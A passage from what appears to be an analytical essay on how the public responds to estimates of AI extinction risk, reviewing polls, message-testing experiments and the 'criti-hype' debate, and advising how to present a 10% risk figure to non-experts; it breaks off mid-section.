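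Doubt that either party would act may better explain why worry has so little effect on votes. In that poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19% the Republicans, and 49% neither. A voter who wants AI slowed down but sees no party likely to do it has little reason to make it one of her top two issues. Pollsters could test this by describing a party with a specific plan and seeing whether more people said AI would decide their vote.

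People who think AI companies are reckless may want outsiders to supervise them, while people who think the companies are dishonest may also dismiss their warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Gallup (2026) reports that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%. When Public First asked about AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity, 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and about half thought the leaders believed their own warnings.

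That question is the closest any of these polls came to measuring disbelief in the estimates, but it is only a loose measure. The half who think the leaders mean what they say may still think the leaders are wrong and the danger is slight. None of the published results show whether people who heard Hubinger's 10% estimate accepted it, or how far they adjusted it.

Limited attention would explain both the 9% of Britons who named AI unprompted and the 6% of American voters who made it a top issue. Busy people can express worry when a pollster asks about AI and then not think about it again for months. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks, much as Wiggins does, that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. His survey offers some support, because voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing,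 where workers have already had the most contact with AI.

But psychic numbing would produce much the same answers. None of the published questions varied the number of deaths or the chance of disaster, so these polls can't distinguish psychic numbing from inattention or detect probability neglect.

The 25% of voters who expected extinction without ranking AI as a top issue are the best people to ask why concern might not lead to action. They had just said that extinction was likely, but they might not have meant much by it. Asking what they would give up to prevent it could help show whether they meant it. If so, they might have had more urgent worries, seen no candidate worth voting for, or felt little about a danger so large.

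## How messages about AI catastrophe change opinions

Opinion polls record what people think but can't show what would change their minds. To learn that, researchers have to give a warning to some people and not to others, or question the same people before and after they hear one. In the few studies that have done this with warnings about AI, participants generally became somewhat more worried, but none of the studies shows that the change lasts beyond the day or leads anyone to act.

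### Five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest and best controlled of these tests. Participants stayed alert to AI's present harms after reading apocalyptic warnings. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people online in 2024 for three experiments, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be consistent across groups.

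The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range. Chance could explain this last rise after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three experiments.

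Even the firmer results don't show that anyone's p(doom) went up. In the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it, and someone can think AI is capable of killing everyone while doubting that it ever will. The researchers noticed this and later asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact, but the only effects on beliefs about extinction that they report in their article concern capability.

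In the third experiment, people rated the impact of AI's existential risks, if they came about, as roughly equal to the impact of its present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Someone who counted deaths would rate extinction far higher, so the result could reflect psychic numbing. But the scale may also have compressed the answers, because someone who rates widespread job losses 7 out of 10 can rate human extinction at most three points higher.

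### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings have long complained that they divert attention from the harm AI already does, to the benefit of the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi tested this and found little sign of such a diversion. After seeing extinction headlines, people rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points out of five in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second figure could be due to chance.

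One result was in the direction critics predicted. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A real effect of that size should have appeared again in the third experiment, which was larger, but there the same measure rose by 0.11 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

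These ratings didn't require anyone to choose between risks, however. A reader can give both extinction and deepfakes a high score, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise notes that the Zurich findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda. The critics' complaint was mostly about institutions, so the findings answer only part of it.

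### An evening at Harvard

Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied a much longer message in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience questioned him for another 13. About 180 people attended and could take an anonymous survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

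The median estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this overstates the change. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each band, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
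|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject.)

The newcomers' estimates probably moved more because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. Having more room to move doesn't explain the difference, since all the groups started with similar estimates. Field similarly found that the views of people who study or work on AI hardly changed after a short reading. The experts' decline comes from two people, too few to support a conclusion.

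Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But an hour spent mostly with one persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not he was right.

The study's main weakness is its lack of a control group. A second audience that heard a talk on another subject, or just answered the questions twice, would have helped show how much of the six-point change came from the arguments. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the study overstates the change. Soares was the speaker and an author of both the book and the study, and Kestin was the moderator. The recording is public, so readers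 can check whether the conversation was balanced.

The audience was also nothing like the public. Its members had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and before it began their mean estimate was already three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. Part of that difference comes from the question, which told them to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose a listener thinks the risk is 70% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and considers the two equally likely. Her overall estimate is

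0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%,

but she would have ticked the 60–80% band. The audience's median of 70% is therefore not a p(doom) in the sense of Hubinger's figure, which came with no such condition.

### From worry to policy

People who change their beliefs about AI risk may not change what they want governments to do. At Harvard, the share of people who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, a net gain of about 11 people. Including those who agreed less strongly, 93% agreed before and 96% after, so few people were left to persuade. People could also agree without supporting any particular law or spending.

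*Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate's write-up of a pilot experiment, reports far larger effects. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risk, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation, including 32% who were "much more supportive". Participants were judging their own change of mind just after reading material meant to persuade them, and many would have known which answer the researcher wanted. The Harvard organizers instead compared people's actual answers and found that a third raised their estimates after an hour. The two studies asked about different things, but the contrast is a reason to distrust people's own accounts of how much a message changed their views.

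There is also evidence that warnings can change beliefs without changing support for a particular policy. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed Americans and Dutch people news items and videos about extinction by AI. According to *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, awareness of the risk rose, but the share who wanted the military involved in AI development did not. This is reasonable, since someone newly afraid of AI has good grounds for keeping it away from armies. It also shows that a warning alone leaves people to decide for themselves what should be done.

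### What "mobilize" measured

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who include staff of the Seismic Foundation, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least motivating for actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

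This method ranks messages against one another but does not show whether any of them works better than no message. The extinction messages could have motivated many people and still ranked last, or all 18 messages could have had no effect. Participants also only predicted their own behavior, without having to sign a petition or write to a representative.

The researchers' own focus groups are a reason to doubt the prediction. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The most successful theme may therefore lead people to retrain rather than contact their representatives.

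Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the average for its whole theme. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, which makes it less likely that the extinction messages did poorly because of bad wording alone, but they tested them before the warnings of September 2026 made the subject front-page news.

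They openly aim to build public pressure for AI regulation. They hope that rules adopted to protect jobs and children, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, would also restrain more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits on chatbots. Even a successful campaign would not change how well the public understands a 10% risk, so the ranking is more useful to a campaigner than to someone who wants people to judge the risk accurately.

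A later test suggests that warnings about extinction may work better at the end of a story than on their own. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions as they listened. The sequence that appealed to both began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. Engagious tests messages commercially and the groups were small, so this is a hypothesis that still needs a proper experiment.

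There is very little evidence on how these messages affect what people do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI, which would be the closest measure, but their article doesn't report the result. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the summits that followed. Searches rose in August 2025, when news broke of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches do reflect something people do unprompted, but the many other news stories at the time may also have affected them.

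No one knows how long any of these effects last. Kestin and Soares questioned their audience only that evening, and the Zurich article describes no later survey of the same people. The effect of five headlines could fade much faster than demand for insurance does after an earthquake.

### Whether the number itself matters

All of these studies compared a warning with no warning, or with a different warning. To test directly whether people respond in proportion to the risk, researchers would tell one group that the chance of extinction is 1%, another 10% and another 50%, or keep the chance the same and vary the number of deaths. A brief search for randomized experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that did either for AI.

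Researchers have used suitable experimental designs, but to test other features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between possible AI regulations that varied at random in details such as their purpose and whether they were national or international. The experiment did not vary how likely or how large the harm was.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* addresses probability more directly, though it concerns extinction in general. In its five studies, 2,147 people in the United States and China thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and participants said the chance would have to be higher before prevention became the top priority. So when asked directly, people think the probability should matter. This is some evidence against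 pure probability neglect, but it only describes a threshold and doesn't show that people's responses grow in proportion to the risk. People may also endorse a principle that they don't follow when they are frightened.

The competing accounts of how people respond make quite different predictions for such an experiment.

| How people respond | Concern at a stated 10%, relative to 1% | Concern at a stated 50%, relative to 10% |
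|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the stated risk | 10 times | 5 times |
| By prospect theory's decision weights | 4.3 times | 2.7 times |
| As in the electric shock experiment | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| In proportion to a risk they only partly believe | 3.8 times | 1.2 times |

The last row describes a listener who trusts bolder claims less. She thinks a 1% estimate has one chance in two of being right, a 10% estimate one in five, and a 50% estimate one in twenty. If the estimate is wrong, she thinks the risk is 0.1%. Her own probabilities are therefore 0.55%, 2.1% and 2.6%. She responds in exact proportion to these probabilities, but judged against the estimates she heard, she seems to follow prospect theory between 1% and 10% and to ignore the odds out of fear between 10% and 50%.

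Measuring only concern could misrepresent how a person responded to a message, so researchers would also have to ask what chance of catastrophe people themselves now give. They would need an outcome that can grow tenfold, such as the delay in new medicines that people would accept for a safer technology, because a five-point scale can't record a change that large. They would also need many participants, because changing one number in a message would probably have less effect than the five headlines in the Zurich experiments, which moved ratings by about a quarter of a point.

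### Warnings from people who sell the technology

Whether people believe an estimate also depends on who gives it. When Evan Hubinger posted his 10% estimate, some people took it for an advertisement. Jones (2026) called it "criti-hype" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the campaign group Pull The Plug. The term means exaggerated self-criticism that shows off a technology's power. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster attract the press and impress investors. Serazio (2026) made the milder claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings can double as a pitch.

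Some people inside the AI industry share this suspicion. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of what criminals might do with it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon released its own security tool, also with restricted access.

Hubinger's post would be odd marketing for Anthropic, though. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* dismisses the probabilities as guesswork but says that the warnings, if meant as marketing, are "a massive failure" because they led politicians to call for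 hearings and pauses just as the companies needed growth to justify selling shares to the public.

The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* gives the fullest reply to the claim that warnings about AI serve company interests. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey are academics with no company ties, and they are about as worried as company staff. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions as well. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

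This is strong evidence that many of the people giving warnings mean them. It doesn't rule out Serazio's claim, which is only that companies also find the warnings useful. Former employees can also have interests of their own. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, but adds that these don't invalidate what the former employees say.

How much a self-interested warning should change someone's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger weren't real. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that AI is seriously dangerous, and thinks that insiders would warn of a real danger 80% of the time. If she thinks they would issue the same warning 40% of the time without any danger, because it sells, her belief after hearing it should be

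(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%.

If the listener thinks insiders would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, her estimate of the danger should rise from 10% to 47%. If she thinks they would give the warning equally often whether or not AI is dangerous, her estimate should stay at 10%. So a listener who is sure that the warnings are marketing has a reason to ignore them, but no reason to conclude that AI is safe. A warning would be evidence of safety only if insiders were more likely to give it when AI is harmless than when it is dangerous.

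Jones expects repeated warnings to make the public suspicious of all claims about AI, including true ones about present harms. That may be happening, but the polls can't show it. About a quarter of Americans told Public First that the warnings were marketing, but nobody had asked the same question earlier, so there is no way to tell whether that share has grown. Fast Company suggests that the warnings have helped to turn people against AI itself, though lost jobs and high energy use could have done that without them.

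Experiments provide only limited evidence on how the messenger affects people's responses. In a study by W. Kip Viscusi, participants trusted the higher of two risk estimates whether it came from industry or government, but the risk wasn't from AI. In an experiment on AI's environmental effects, it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Neither messenger profits from selling AI, so we can infer little about Hubinger from the result. A closer test would attribute the same 10% estimate to a researcher at an AI company, one who had resigned, and an academic, then ask people whether the speaker is sincere and, separately, whether the number is right.

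## How to present a risk estimate to non-experts

Someone who presents a 10% risk may want to inform readers or get them to act. Readers are informed if they can later say what might happen, by when and how likely it is, and if they would have reacted differently to 1% or 50%. Signing a petition shows that they were moved to act. A photograph of an empty city might get many people to sign without teaching them the probability. Readers who learn the probability from a careful table might not sign, because some will decide that the estimate is too doubtful to act on. Campaigners can reasonably choose the format that gets the most people to act, but a format that makes a 10% risk look bigger will do the same for a 1% risk, so it doesn't help readers tell the two apart.

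Psychologists have tested most of the choices a presenter has to make in experiments about diseases, accidents and official statistics. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with AI risk, so the advice based on them is an extrapolation.

### Percentages, frequencies and odds

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers looked for the best way to tell people their chance of dying if they caught the virus. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes an experiment in which 700 people rated five risks between 0.1% and 20% on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Some saw percentages and others saw frequencies, such as 120 in 1,000 instead of 12%. When people had no other information, those who saw frequencies rated every risk higher.

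The college graduates surveyed about extinction gave far lower estimates in "1 in X" than in percentages, but they were using a different format from "120 in 1,000" and had to produce a number, whereas the Covid participants only had to read one. Someone filling in X can make it as large as she likes, while someone who reads "120 in 1,000" may picture the 120 people who die. *What Is My Cancer Risk?*, a study of online risk calculators, warns that frequencies can make people exaggerate a risk in this way. So the graduates' low answers don't show that a risk will look small to people who read it as "1 in X".

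Frequencies can also mislead readers about the risk of extinction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical leaflets and similar aids, advises against "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whose chance this is. The guide prefers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". But a reader who sees "10 in 100" in an estimate of AI risk may conclude that AI is certain to kill 10 of every 100 people, or 820 million, rather than that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. "In 10 out of 100 possible futures" avoids this mistake, but it sounds as though the estimate came from counting futures. A plain percentage with the word "everyone" in the same sentence is probably safer.

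Frequencies are more useful for comparing small estimates, if they all have the same denominator. Most people can easily see that the tournament superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI, about 4 in 1,000, is lower than the experts' 30 in 1,000. The same estimates written as 1 in 263 and 1 in 33 may be harder to compare, because the larger number is the smaller risk.

In the Covid experiment, the description of the patient had a much larger effect than the format of the risk. Participants given deliberately mismatched cases rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. This isn't necessarily irrational. The numbers obviously didn't suit the patients, so participants may have trusted their own knowledge instead. Readers may treat estimates of AI risk the same way. Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot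 that writes emails has a reason to doubt a 10% estimate, and rewriting it as "100 in 1,000" won't remove that reason.

### Words and numbers

People disagree about what words for probability mean. "Small" can mean 2% to one person and 10% to another, according to *What Is My Cancer Risk?*. For human extinction, that is the difference between 164 million and 820 million expected deaths. Numbers alone can also be hard to interpret, since many people don't know whether a 7% lifetime risk of breast cancer is high or low. The usual advice is therefore to give both the number and a description in words.

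The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its probability words numerically. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they thought the words meant. The answers were too close to 50%, even when people could look up the definitions. They matched the definitions better when each sentence included the range next to the word, and Budescu and colleagues later found the same in 24 countries.

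The IPCC's probability terms would be a poor fit for extinction risk. Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate is on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so someone who writes that AI is unlikely to kill everyone within ten years may agree with him completely, but most readers would find the sentence reassuring. The IPCC's terms describe only probability, while people usually also consider how bad an outcome is before they call a risk slight or serious. For example, they would call a 10% chance of a fatal allergic reaction serious even though they would call the same chance of rain slight.

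Officials tend to avoid both numbers and defined terms when they talk about AI. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that many experts take seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), but an expert could do so whether they put the probability at 0.1% or 50%.

### Ranges and trust

Experts may prefer a single figure because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One of the unemployment groups saw only the official estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were out of work. Another also saw a range of 1,413,000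 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 without any caveat, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range could be chance, but the drop for the sentence is too large for that. When the researchers pooled four experiments, ranges reduced trust in the number slightly and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where some of the 1,531 participants read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure about as much as the others did.

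Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they tested Covid statistics on 10,519 people. *Paper Summary*, a post on the AI Impacts blog, concludes that it is fine to express uncertainty to the public in numbers, and adds that people *should* be less confident in an uncertain figure. But averages can hide disagreement between readers. In earlier studies of environmental risks, reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite.

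These experiments are encouraging for people who want to publish ranges for AI risk, but the main ones all used facts about the present. A forecast of extinction is much less certain than a count of the unemployed. The range in the first experiment went about 5% above and below the estimate, while the upper quartile of the AI Impacts survey is 25 times the lower one. In the closest match, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust held up when people saw both the estimate and the range, but fell when they saw only the range. This suggests giving the researchers' median of 10% along with the quartiles of 1% and 25%.

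Readers may still not appreciate how wide that range is. In one experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of a range, and people thought the number was about equally uncertain each time. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, so writing "an estimated 10%" does little to convey uncertainty.

A range of opinions also differs from a margin of error. Statisticians calculate the range for unemployment from their sample size, and the true figure usually lies inside it. The range from 1% to 25% shows how far AI researchers disagree. About half of them gave answers at its ends or outside it, and all the researchers could be wrong. A presenter should therefore write that researchers disagree, instead of printing "10% (1–25%)" as if someone had measured the risk.

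### Years and decades

The seat belt study that Sunstein cites, which Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978, also tested whether people respond differently when the same danger is stated over a longer period. The tiny chance of dying on a single trip persuaded few people, but 39% of those told the chance over a lifetime of driving expected to wear a belt more often.

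*Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) puts an American's chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 9,395 in a given year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Converting between the two is reasonable because next year's roads will be much like this year's. AI is changing quickly, so a 10% risk over ten years could mean almost no risk in the first year and several percentage points in the last. Spreading that risk evenly gives 1.05% a year, and carrying that rate forward for 78 years, roughly the lifetime behind Geier's figures, gives 56%. Hubinger claimed neither figure, and a presenter who used either would misrepresent him.

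It is safer to keep the forecaster's own deadline, and to show several if the forecaster gave several. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave separate estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Readers who see all three can tell how the risk builds up without assuming a constant rate.

### Comparison with familiar risks

A small probability means little to most people on its own. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and tested whether comparisons, such as the risk of dying in a car crash, helped them judge which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, in particular comparison scenarios placed along the probability scale, so that they can draw on their own feelings about each one.

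The table below shows what such a scale might look like for AI. The figure for flying comes from Likelier's *Plane crash*, which calculates a lifetime risk from counts of passengers and accidents by Arnold Barnett of MIT.

| Event | Who dies | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A fatal accident on one commercial flight | The passenger | 1 in 13.7 million |
| A fatal car crash within a year (American) | One person | 1 in 9,395 |
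| Extinction by AI before 2100, median superforecaster | Everyone | 1 in 263 |
| A fatal car crash within a lifetime (American) | One person | 1 in 120 |
| Extinction by AI before 2100, median expert | Everyone | 1 in 33 |
| AI kills everyone by September 2036, Hubinger | Everyone | More than 1 in 10 |

The table compares Hubinger's estimate with familiar dangers and shows that even the superforecasters' figure is far above the risk of flying. But the middle column is easy to overlook, and a reader who compares only the chances might think the superforecasters consider AI less worrying than driving, because 1 in 263 is less than 1 in 120. The periods also differ, and only the figures for flights and car crashes are based on records. Geier's article has the same weakness when it reports that an American is likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash, because only the car-crash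 figure comes from counted deaths.

The choice of comparisons may also raise or lower people's estimates. A list of lightning strikes and future presidents may have helped push the graduates' estimates towards one in many millions. In the interviews behind the Covid study, people generally didn't find comparisons with other causes of death helpful, and found it easier to imagine a person with that level of risk. The researchers later showed participants a 2% risk on a scale marked with the average risks for people aged 50, 70 and 85. These participants thought the risk was slightly lower than did those who saw a scale without those averages, but they were no less worried. Comparing people at different levels of risk wouldn't work for AI extinction, because everyone would face the same fate.

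### The aircraft comparison

In 2026 people most often compared AI to flying. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. In *The rhetoric of ruin* (2026), a blog essay, an airline's chief executive tells passengers that any plane, or possibly every plane, could crash, though he can't estimate the odds and the company's profits depend on their flying.

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians, and 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel (2026) writes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that flying carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. He estimates that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, which he likens to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

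The comparison with flying shows readers, without any mathematics, how far a 10% risk is from anything the public accepts elsewhere. If the risk of dying is 1 in 30 million per flight, a person would have to take about 865 flights a day for ten years to reach 10%. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a draft on the forum LessWrong, objects that many people are comfortable with chances of extinction far above the limits regulators set for risks to individual lives.

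But the comparison also makes the AI estimate look better founded than it is. Barnett could count boardings and deaths, while no one has counted anything comparable for AI. Even with those counts, his estimate of 1 in 13.7 million is about twice Noetel's, which shows how much an estimate can vary with the years and methods chosen. The chief executive in *The rhetoric of ruin* is more honest about this than Boeing's imaginary head of safety, because he admits that he doesn't know the odds. His passengers have to decide whether to get off without knowing whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten million.

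Noetel's Dreamliner comparison is misleading in a different way, because it converts one possible event into a steady average, as the figure of 820 million expected deaths does. If five Dreamliners crashed every day, the public would see the wreckage on the news and regulators would ground the planes within a week, whereas a risk of extinction could produce no deaths for years and then kill everyone.

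Noetel doesn't show how he reached 4,000, and the figure is far less exact than it looks because it depends heavily on what "catastrophe" means. The lowest forecast he quotes is a 2% chance by 2100. If that means everyone dies, the expected toll is 164 million deaths, or about 2.2 million a year over 75 years. That is nearly 15,000 times the annual toll from flying. If it means a tenth of humanity dies, the multiple is about 1,500. Both multiples are enormous, so his conclusion that AI falls short of airline standards still holds.

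His survey has more useful results than the 94% who agreed that AI should be as safe as a plane. That question didn't state a probability or ask people to give anything up. When the researchers described a ten-year delay in advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% of Australians supported it, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half wouldn't accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The published article doesn't report any version of the delay question with different probabilities, so we can't tell whether a cut from 5% to 4% would have been as popular.

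### Official risk scales

People judge large numbers better when they see several together, as the students who compared three disease treatments did. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lets readers compare risks at a glance by placing them on a grid with five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. A pandemic caused by an unknown disease has a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact. A national power cut is also catastrophic but has a low likelihood. However, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is written for professionals and directs households to other guidance.

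The grid would handle extinction badly because its top impact level has no upper limit. A national power cut, a loss of drinking water and the death of everyone in Britain would all score 5 for impact. The likelihood bands rise roughly fivefold at each step, so the grid shows large differences in probability, but it doesn't show how much worse the end of the country would be than a terrible disaster. Psychic numbing is supposed to make people's feelings similarly insensitive to scale. The register also uses "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which leave out highly unlikely extremes.

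AI does not have its own square on the grid. The government treats it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a different method. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about adding loss of control to the next edition by saying that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes such scenarios (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

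We can still work out where Hubinger's estimate would fall. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, sets a period of five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious threats. The table treats his figure as exactly 10% and spreads it evenly over the ten years, which he didn't do himself.

| Official scale | Period | Chance in that period | Label |
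|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Ten years | 10% | Between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" |
| UK register, accidents and natural hazards | Five years | 5.1% | 4 out of 5, "high" |
| UK register, malicious threats | Two years | 2.1% | 3 out of 5 |

The same risk estimate would be called "unlikely" in a climate report and "high" in the British risk register. Its score in the register would also depend on whether civil servants classed an AI turning against people as an accident or an attack. Each label is correct on its own scale, but a newspaper that used one without explaining the scale would mislead its readers.

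The IPCC's confidence ratings would suit AI risk estimates better than its likelihood terms, such as "unlikely". The IPCC rates confidence in a finding separately from likelihood, based on the amount of evidence and the level of expert agreement. An author could likewise give a 10% chance and add that confidence is low. Readers would then know that the figure might change a great deal, which "unlikely" doesn't convey.

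The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, is the nearest equivalent of an IPCC report for AI. Its executive summary gives no probability of catastrophe. It says current systems are not yet capable enough to pose a danger of loss of control but are improving in relevant ways. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts differ widely on how likely such scenarios are.

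A large international group would understandably avoid a number its members might never agree on. But the summary also expresses the hope that institutions will act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which requires some idea of the likelihood. The statement about current systems is also easy to misread. It describes AI at the end of 2025, whereas Hubinger was talking about any AI that might exist by 2036, so both could be right.

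A presenter could improve on the British grid by including the largest possible losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI disaster by 2050 with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62%, and the chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2%. Readers who see both figures can tell that experts consider a small disaster likely and a vast one unlikely. If each event only just reached its threshold in deaths, the expected loss would be 31 lives for the first and 16.4 million for the second. It would be worth testing whether seeing both figures makes people more sensitive to the size of the loss, as it did with diseases.

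### Three versions of Hubinger's estimate

"Over 10% within the next decade" is too short to stand alone. It leaves out what would happen, who thinks so, what other experts think, how anyone could know, and what the speaker expects governments to do. The speaker's expectations of governments matter because most forecasts of catastrophe include some guess about policy. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who expects strict rules can give a low chance of extinction while thinking that unregulated AI would be very dangerous.

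The shortest acceptable version is probably a single sentence:

> Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill every human by September 2036.

A fuller version adds the rest:

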